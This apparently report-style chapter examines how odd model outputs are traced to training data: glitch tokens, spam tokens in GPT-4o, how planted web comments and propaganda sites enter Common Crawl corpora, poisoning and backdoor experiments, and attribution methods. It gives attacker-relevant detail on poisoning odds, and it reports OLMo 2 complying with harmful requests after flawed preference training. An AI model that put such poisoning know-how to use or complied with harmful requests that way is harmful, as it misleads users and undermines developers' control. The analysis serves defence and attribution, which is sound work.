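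These results come from fine-tuning on narrow tasks, not from pretraining. But a web corpus also contains contrasting examples, because nearly every document lacks any given rare phrase. An accidental trigger seems most likely when a phrase occurs mainly alongside one kind of odd text, and that text rarely occurs without the phrase. A rare phrase can still be an imprecise trigger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), short medical phrases that were rare in ordinary text made poor triggers, because the planted behaviour often appeared without them.

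Odd pairings of this kind also occur without an attacker. *A new class of glitch tokens BPE subtoken artifacts BSA* describes a 64-character run of the garbled letters Ã and Â in OpenWebText, a recreation of the training data for OpenAI's early model GPT-2. The run occurs 9,468 times, always on pages from archive.org, and one page continues the pattern for 200,000 characters. A model trained on this data would probably continue such a run with more garbled text. The coincidence is less striking than the count makes it seem, because a single page can supply thousands of the occurrences.

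### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT about the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it treated the string as the word "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A related model, GPT-3, answered similar requests with evasions such as "I can't hear you", and sometimes with insults. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied, "You're a jerk."

The models had not learned these replies from any document. The problem began with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A string that is frequent enough becomes one token. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, and it has to learn useful values for that list from text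 containing the token.

SolidGoldMagikarp was a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, the usernames of several of the forum's most prolific members ended up in the vocabulary this way. Other strange tokens came from video-game logs and the code of online shops. Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one r/counting member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there.

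A string can be common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The model then has a token for the string but has had little training on it. A reader commenting under the original report, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, explains that the model's mechanism for repeating a word doesn't work on a token that it never had to learn to repeat.

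Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this explanation on OLMo, an open model for which they could count how often each token appeared in the training text. The less often a token appeared, the more its embedding resembled those of tokens that never appeared. They then prompted models to repeat suspect tokens, and confirmed a token as faulty if the model assigned it a probability below 1% for every prompt.

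Comparing models that share a tokenizer strengthens the case. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained their tokenizer and model on the same corpus, and 10 of 993 suspect tokens proved faulty. OLMo reused that tokenizer with different training data, and 178 of 993 proved faulty. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was faulty in GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in the GPT-2 models that Land and Bartolo tested.

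Merging can also leave a useless fragment behind. The token " practition" was a step toward " practitioner", which then got its own token. The fragment appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings and broken lines. Merging made this token rare without anyone removing text from the corpus. The reason is less certain for the Reddit names in GPT-3, because OpenAI has not released the training data.

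Someone who had seen only the conversations could have argued persuasively that the model had a backdoor, because a meaningless string reliably produced an unrelated word while the model otherwise behaved normally. The string was a real person's username. Another of the affected names belonged to someone who had posted numbers more than 160,000 times in one forum, which looks like a flooding campaign to anyone who doesn't know what the posts contained.

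EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models kept the peculiar reactions of the base models they came from. A reaction that survives post-training is therefore no evidence that someone planted it, although its survival could seem to support the backdoor theory. The problem remains, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that doesn't retrain the model.

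The best check is to look for undertraining. If the token's embedding resembles those of unused tokens and the name is nearly missing from the training text, undertraining is a good explanation that doesn't require an attacker. A backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues planted would instead leave many training documents containing both the trigger and the response.

### Gambling phrases in GPT's vocabulary

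When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that much of its new vocabulary came from spam. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a journalist's report that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled every token of more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary, over 1,600 in all. They classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 were sexual, and most of the rest advertised videos or games or made little sense. The older GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens. The problem then spread to OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models, whose tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, according to their documentation.

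The models often could not repeat or explain tokens from their own vocabularies. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones, and it correctly explained 88% of the normal tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the same phrases, which its older vocabulary split into several smaller tokens.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the spam was in the pretraining data but not in later training data. On this account, the model learned that spam phrases appear together but never learned to use them in conversation, so when given one phrase it tends to produce another. As a brief check, they looked at a news page in mC4, a public web corpus. Most of the page was normal, but one gambling phrase appeared 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom.

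That page shows how such associations could form, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned them this way. A vocabulary is evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer, and the model's training data may have been different. OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from uncleaned text, then filtered out much of the spam before training the model. In that case the cause would be closer to SolidGoldMagikarp's, because the model would rarely have seen the tokens.

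The same difficulty affects the study's best-known estimate, that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. The method relies on the order in which a tokenizer adds tokens. Frequent strings tend to join the vocabulary early and get low ID numbers, so the researchers fitted a curve of the form

*F*(*i*) = *a* · *i*^*b*,

where *F* is a token's frequency, *i* is its ID and *b* is negative. They estimated *a* and *b* from public corpora and applied the curve to the actress's name, which has the ID 185,946. They then converted the frequency of the name into a share of web pages.

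To check their estimate, the researchers mixed pages about the actress into a public corpus at the estimated rate and built a new tokenizer. Her name received the ID 181,497, close to the original. On mC4, their method put polluted Chinese text at 3.13%, while the true figure was 2.14%. These results suggest that the estimate is roughly the right size if OpenAI's data resembled the public corpora, but they acknowledge that they can't verify it for GPT-4o.

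GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score makes it less likely that a safety rule stopped the other models from repeating gambling phrases, though an investigator who saw only a single failure might have suspected such a rule. A rule against gambling would also not explain why the models failed on harmless phrases. The hundreds of gambling phrases in the vocabulary seem to have come from ordinary spam rather than an attack on OpenAI by gambling companies. The companies had certainly flooded the web, and in the case of the news page somebody seems to have put advertising on a site that wasn't theirs. But such spam normally aims to attract customers and raise a site's search ranking, and nothing in the vocabulary suggests that its writers were thinking about language models.

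## Which comments, adverts and influence sites survive into training data

In the experiments with planted documents, researchers put the text straight into the training data. Text on the open web gets there only if a crawler collects it, a text-extraction program keeps it, and it passes several filters. Most pages are lost in this process, and the losses differ greatly between reader comments, adverts and propaganda articles.

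### Lapsed addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Early demonstrations concerned a few well-known sources. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections released as lists of web addresses, without the pictures. Anyone training on such a collection had to download the pictures, and some of the addresses had since lapsed and were for sale. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. They also estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of the documents in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, even if editors soon reverted them. They did not carry out either attack.

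They looked for signs that somebody else had bought lapsed addresses by searching for sites where the pictures had changed and the address had a new owner. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such site among those hosting more than ten images. A speculator had bought the address and replaced every picture with an advert. That could affect what a model learned, but the speculator evidently wanted visitors.

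Changed pictures were too common to be suspicious in themselves. About 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures.

After Carlini and colleagues' warning, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes, which let users check whether a file has changed. Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by delaying them until editors have checked recent changes. Common Crawl is harder to protect because, as the researchers point out, nobody has a trusted copy of the whole web to compare it with.

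### The odds for a comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider adds to somebody else's web page would end up in a corpus built from Common Crawl. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text captured, if the page accepts it) × P(page passes the filters, if the text is captured).

The team used saved pages from the December 2025 crawl and didn't post anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 38 words, then ran the pages through the software used to build Olmo 3's corpus. The table applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

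| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three kinds of filter together pass 5.5% of pages, so the chance of inclusion is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the separate steps multiply to 0.13%.)

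Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. However, the comparison assumes that an attacker comments on every page that has comments, about 73 million pages in the August 2026 crawl. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a filtered corpus. Because filtering removes so many other pages, the planted ones would make up more than 0.13% of what remained. The figure shows how much opportunity an attacker has, but it doesn't measure how much planted text any real corpus contains.

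The share open to attackers may also be smaller than 3.4%. In a breakdown by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the chance of inclusion to about 0.03%, which is below Wikipedia's share. That figure is probably too low, because a determined attacker can create an account. But any spam protection on the sites' own servers, which Graf and colleagues could not see, would reduce both estimates.

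At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The rest would leave traces in server logs and moderation queues on thousands of unrelated sites, where an investigator could still look for them.

### Planted and ordinary comments look alike to a filter

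The most useful result for attribution is that pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

Suppose that 1 in 100 comments on crawled pages were planted. With these pass rates, about 1 in 130 would be planted after filtering. The filters would remove the great majority of both planted and ordinary comments but barely change the mixture. A developer therefore can't conclude that a comment is sincere just because it passed the filters. Removal isn't a sign of bad faith either, since about 93% of pages with ordinary comments also fail.

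This happens because the filters assess whole pages. If the contractor in Eastmere posts his accusation under a newspaper article about the waterworks, he adds a line or two to several hundred words of ordinary journalism. Whether the page passes depends mainly on the article, so the retired plumber's comment would have almost exactly the same chance of surviving.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and trigger strings in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most crude backdoors but leaves most false claims in place. It also removes the original wording, which an investigator would need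 to match a claim to the comment it came from. The contractor's accusation, for example, might end up in the corpus as a neutral sentence about the history of Eastmere's water supply.

Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from articles so that developers can filter or remove them. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page, which could help with attribution as well as safety because it would show when a claim suddenly appeared beneath many unrelated articles. Removing every comment would be simpler but would also remove sincere ones.

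### Adverts arrive empty

Programmatic adverts, which advertising networks place automatically on other people's pages, appear only when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript. Common Crawl saves pages without running it, so it misses the adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advert slots on about 330,000 crawled pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty containers.

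The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the code. Most slots now filled, but 76% held a separate embedded page whose contents were not part of the main page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. About two-thirds of this text was topic links that Google generates when it has no advert to show, and the rest was stray code.

These results don't cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or adverts that publishers build into their own pages. A comment containing hidden promotion gets the same treatment as any other comment, so the paid recommendation for a water filter in Eastmere has a much better chance of reaching a training corpus than the maker's official banner advert.

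### A brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues tested what such comments do to a model in a separate experiment. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text, planting short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. These passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then gave each model ordinary instruction tuning, with no planted text.

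The test used pairs of answers that were identical except that the two brand names were swapped. The score was the percentage of pairs in which a model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand, so 50% meant no preference. The base model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5% when trained on clean text and 71.5% when 0.1% of the training text was planted. The table shows the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

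| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In the two largest base models, one hundredth as much planted text still produced more than half of the effect. After tuning, the effect in the largest model was only 2 or 3 points, however much planted text it was trained on. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference that small could be chance. The planted passages in this table were also laid out like a chat between a user and an assistant. Passages without the user and assistant labels, which look more like real comments, moved the largest base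 model by 18.2 points, but after tuning it was 0.3 points below the clean model.

The passages were much more repetitive than real opinion would be. The team used 40 passages for each pair of brands, and the largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens. Each passage would have had to appear tens of thousands of times to fill 0.1% of that, and a few hundred times to fill even 0.001%. Deduplication might remove some of this repetition from a real corpus.

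An investigator who tests only the finished assistant can learn very little about whether text was planted. A base model can learn a clear preference from planted text and lose nearly all of it in tuning, so a neutral assistant doesn't show that the text was absent. A slight preference doesn't show that text was planted either, because the smallest clean model scored 56.5% after tuning, higher than the 54.0% of the largest model trained with the most planted text.

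### Influence sites in Common Crawl

An operation that runs its own websites doesn't need anyone else's comment section, so the first probability in the HALFLIFE formula is 1, but capture and filtering still matter. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for several state-linked operations. The lab then tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta whose knowledge ends in December 2023, had memorised articles, prompting it with the opening sentence of each.

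| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did Llama complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article on "biolabs" | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's RRN site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge articles | Pages with no article text | No |
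| A press release linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Its articles, like the adverts, did not reach the archive because they were loaded with JavaScript. This seems to have been an accident of web design. Press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and Llama could complete one from March 2023 about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War. But the commercial service PR Newswire also carried that release, so the model may have learned it from a site unconnected to Glassbridge.

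### Forty thousand Pravda pages

The Pravda network consists almost entirely of posts republished from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). By late October 2026, CheckFirst had collected just over 15 million of the network's articles, from 88 websites in 47 languages. The English-language hub published 2.4 million of them.

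The 40,000 archived pages are therefore less than 2% of what the hub has published, although some of its articles appeared after DFRLab made its count. The increase from 37 pages also reflects a change in the crawler's behaviour. The network had been publishing in English since 2023, but Common Crawl did not collect many of its pages until November 2024. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably started to rank the site as more valuable.

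It is unclear how many of those pages would survive filtering. In *Olmo 3*, the rule-based and language filters kept about 15% of web documents. At that rate, about 6,000 of the Pravda pages would remain before deduplication and quality grading. But an average rate is a poor guide to a single site, because a blocklist can remove the whole site. Deduplication could also remove a larger share of the network's pages than of most publishers' pages, since its articles are copies. Few of these pages could have reached Olmo 3's training data, because its crawls end in 2024.

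DFRLab expects the pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't establish this. The lab cites the finding about 250 planted documents, but those documents all paired one trigger with gibberish, whereas the Pravda pages cover many subjects in ordinary news prose. DFRLab also points out that the English site provides a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers. Ordinary news sites provide sitemaps too, so this is weak evidence that anyone was targeting language models.

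Llama's December 2023 cutoff rules out a direct test of most of this material, because a model can't reproduce an article published after its training text was collected. CheckFirst's archive includes articles from June 2023 onwards, but Common Crawl had captured only 37 English ones by November 2024. If Llama failed to complete a Pravda article, the most likely reason would be that the article was not in its training data. The lab could not easily switch to a newer base model, because few large ones are publicly available, and the later training of chat models interferes with this sort of test.

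A newer base model would solve only part of the problem, because a model that completed a Pravda article perfectly might have learned the text from the Russian news agency TASS or from a Telegram post. To trace the text to the network, an investigator would need the model to reproduce a passage found only in the network's copies, such as an odd mistranslation.

A site's name can mislead investigators before they test any model. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024, using a list of 306 domains associated with the network, and counted nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone. But the matches go back to 2013, a decade before the earliest article in CheckFirst's archive. About a third were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth", and both a Slovak daily newspaper, Pravda, and a leading Ukrainian news site,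 Ukrainska Pravda, use the word in their names. Many matches may therefore come from ordinary newspapers. Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents to be hardcore propaganda.

The same search found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered corpus from Nvidia, and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi took this as a sign that subtle propaganda gets past filters. Genuine newspapers would produce the same pattern, since quality filters are supposed to favour well-edited text.

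### What a completed article proves

In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article that repeated false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama's version of the article is good evidence that the model had trained on that text or something very close to it, because a match of that length is very unlikely to be accidental.

DFRLab suggests that Llama could recite the article because Common Crawl had captured it so often. That explanation is less certain, because deduplication removes repeated captures of one page, like these seventeen, and DFRLab notes that Meta does its own deduplication. Copies on other websites, with different headlines and surrounding text, would be harder to remove and could be enough for a model to recite the text, as in the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats that experiment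 on a version of OLMo 2. Software licences, which many sites reprint, were especially common among the passages that model could recite.

Even if Llama learned the article from RT's own site, that would not make the article a data attack. RT published it about two months after ChatGPT's release, as part of a story that Russian outlets had been telling human readers for some time.

By contrast, DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any pages from RRN, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the 2023 crawls contained nearly 10,000 of them. DFRLab correctly concludes that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily become training data. But the failed completions don't show that Meta left the pages out, because models can't recite most of what they train on.

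In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 30-billion-parameter model could reproduce documents from its training data, which they had assembled themselves. They gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of that data and compared its continuation with the real second half. Only 51 continuations were even moderately similar, and 36 of those were translations or computer code, which are easier to predict than ordinary prose. If the team had treated a failed completion as proof that a document was not in the training data, they would have been wrong about nearly every document in the test.

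Some training methods make recitation rarer still. *Apertus* (2025) tested two models whose training data repeated passages from books up to 128 times, and neither could recite them. The training method leaves some tokens out of the training signal so that a model doesn't learn long passages as unbroken sequences. An RRN article could therefore have influenced Llama even though the model can't recite it.

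### State media that nobody smuggled in

Filtered corpora contain much more openly published state media than Pravda content. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used corpus filtered from Common Crawl, for the websites of known state outlets. They found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state media, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages in DFRLab's count of the unfiltered crawl. Some of the state media pages are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl.

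Among English pages from state and public media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It jumped in 2016 because the number of government-controlled pages increased. The latest jump began in 2024, probably because many independent broadcasters had told crawlers not to collect their pages. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. A model trained on the newer crawls would therefore get a larger share of its state and public media news from government-controlled outlets, even if no government had done anything new. The effect on a model may be small, because state and public media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the period.

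The proportions are much higher in languages with less text online. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of the corpus. Government-controlled outlets accounted for nearly 60% of the state-media pages in each language.

Blocking known propaganda sites removes only part of the propaganda. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the marked results, because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites.

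Similarly, Bergmanis and colleagues removed sites banned in the European Union, including the Pravda network, from their training data and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left. They then sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This presumably also removed texts by Russian writers who opposed the war.

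### From an archived page to an accusation

A page's presence in Common Crawl proves that a crawler fetched that address on a certain date. If the saved file contains the article, it also proves what the page contained then, which is useful because a propaganda site can later change or delete its pages. It doesn't prove that a developer trained on the page. Olmo 3's final mix, for example, kept only about 1 in 80 of the web documents the team started with. Showing that the page changed a model would require comparing that model with one trained without the page, and DFRLab had no such model.

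Evidence of purpose has to come from other sources, such as leaked documents. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, intended to shape how both people and AI chatbots understand political issues.

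If genuine, the files are the kind of evidence that would distinguish the contractor in Eastmere from the plumber. They concern the agency's own projects, so they can't establish what the Pravda network's operators intended.

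## Tracing an output back to documents in an open model

In 2025 one version of OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published all of the model's training data, so its staff could look for the source of the mistake. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes how they found the date in post-training examples. Ai2 then removed text containing such dates from the post-training data of a larger version.

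This is strong evidence about how the model learned the false date, because the date appeared in the data for a particular training stage. Liu says only that the model "may have learned" the date there, and doesn't report whether the larger version stopped making the mistake. Nothing suggests an attack. Post-training data often includes answers written by other chatbots, and the date may have been true of one of them.

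### Matching the words

Ai2 found the date with OLMoTrace, a tool that compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence.
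2. Keep the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and combine extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards sharing distinctive words with the question and answer.

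Searching 4.6 trillion tokens this way takes 4.46 seconds on average. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool needs 40 terabytes of fast disk space but no specialised AI chips.

The matches are only leads, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer. GPT-4o rated the top document for each of 98 conversations and classified 63% as being on the right topic. The limit of ten documents can also hide the scale of a campaign. If 300 sites carried the same sentence about Eastmere's water, a user would see only ten of them, although the underlying index could count them all.

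The method fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer passages.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions can connect texts that have no words in common. They start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An investigator calculates the gradient for the unwanted answer and for each training document, then compares them. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the influence of document *z* on answer *a* is

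*I*(*z*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient and *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. A high score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. Dividing by the curvature gives less weight to changes that the rest of the training data would strongly resist.

The formula assumes that training stopped exactly where the loss was lowest, which is rarely true of a language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate *H* or leave it out. *DebugLM* (2026) adds that the estimates become unstable when a model goes through several training stages with different data and goals, as chatbots do.

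*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests a simplified version. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. A randomly chosen insecure piece scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. A text search would have found nothing, because harmful advice and faulty code share hardly any wording.

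Their method left out *H* and used only the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. At that speed, the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take the same chips about 140 days. Most studies of pretraining therefore use a sample. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that scored 5.68 million documents, less than 1% of Olmo 3's corpus, to find which kinds of writing support social reasoning. A sample of that size works for a broad category such as literature, but it would probably miss all forty pages of a campaign about one town's water.

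Documents with high scores don't always contain the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues measured how often they do, using facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, only 19% named both parts of the fact, such as the city and the country, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research in which the gap between scoring high and containing the claim narrowed as models grew, so the gap may be wider in the small models tested than in larger ones.

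### A leaflet and a rumour

Suppose an open model writes, "Eastmere's tap water comes from the council's works at Mill Lane and is not safe to drink." The training data includes a council leaflet that says, "Eastmere's tap water comes from the council's works at Mill Lane and is tested every week." It also includes the retired plumber's sentence, "The council has known about the lead since 2019 and is keeping quiet."

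The leaflet shares 13 consecutive words with the answer, and the plumber's page shares two ("and is"). A text search would rank the leaflet first, but the leaflet explains only the harmless half of the answer.

To find the source of the other half, the investigator calculates the gradient for the words "not safe to drink" alone. In a simplified example, the model has two parameters and *H* is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The gradient for the unwanted words is (1, 2).

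| Document | Longest shared run | Gradient | Score without *H* | Score with *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council leaflet | 13 words | (4, 0) | 1×4 + 2×0 = 4 | 4/4 + 0/1 = 1 |
| Plumber's page | 2 words | (1, 1) | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 | 1/4 + 2/1 = 2.25 |

With the full formula, the plumber's page has more than twice the leaflet's influence. Leaving out *H* saves computation but reverses the order, so an investigator who used that approximation would blame the council's own leaflet.

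Now suppose that 39 other pages repeat the rumour in different words. The model gives "not safe to drink" a probability of 70%. Retraining without the plumber's page lowers this to 69%, and retraining without all 40 pages lowers it to 10%. The plumber's page was the better lead, but removing it alone makes almost no difference.

### Retraining without the suspects

To test whether the answer depends on the suspect documents, the investigator retrains the model without them and asks again. She also needs a model trained without an equally large random set of documents, since removing any data may change the answer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, compares removing 60,000 sentences chosen by influence with removing equally large sets chosen by shared vocabulary or at random.

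Retraining a large model is prohibitively expensive. According to *Olmo 3*, producing the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. One retrained model may not be enough, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random starting points and 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a small model's training data. The same design with Olmo 3 would cost about $7 billion.

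| Method | Example of the cost | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 4.5 seconds per answer, once the index exists | Which documents contain the wording, and at which training stage? |
| Influence estimates | An hour on eight H100s for 939,343 examples | Which documents probably contributed? |
| Retraining | About $2.75 million for one large model | Would the behaviour have occurred without them? |

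Small models are affordable to retrain. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more small, fully open models in November 2026, the smallest with 275 million parameters. But a result from a model that small may not hold for a large one.

The other way to save money is to repeat only the training stage that caused the fault. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for a real fault in OLMo 2. Ai2, the model's developer, gave it preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind to favour. Afterwards, the model complied much more readily with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Ai2 had also published the version from before preference training, and that version still refused these requests, so Goodfire knew which stage to examine.

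The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a refusal and a harmful answer. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched that pattern. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Repeating preference training without the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut it by 78%.

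Ranking the pairs cost about $30 after setup, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model read them all. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, using either alternative to choose them reduced the behaviour less.

The pairs look like labelling mistakes, and nobody seems to have planted them. But an outsider who saw only the finished model might have suspected sabotage, because adding a word limit turned a refusal into compliance. The dataset recorded which of 20 language models wrote each answer, and removing the worst four models' answers cut the behaviour by 84%. Web text rarely has such a reliable record of authorship.

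In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), Goodfire later studied Olmo 3's preference data with a method that predicts such changes before training. Ai2 reports that the method traced part of another rise in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. It also revealed that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no one had thought to test for.

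### How well the methods score

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the documents that support them. The comparison also includes simpler methods that do not estimate influence.

In the toxicity task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. Each method ranked the examples using some known unsafe ones as a guide. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe replies to toxic requests, such as refusals. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every other example, while random ranking would score about 0.01.

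| Method | Ordinary chats | Safe replies added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Similar internal activity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradients), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
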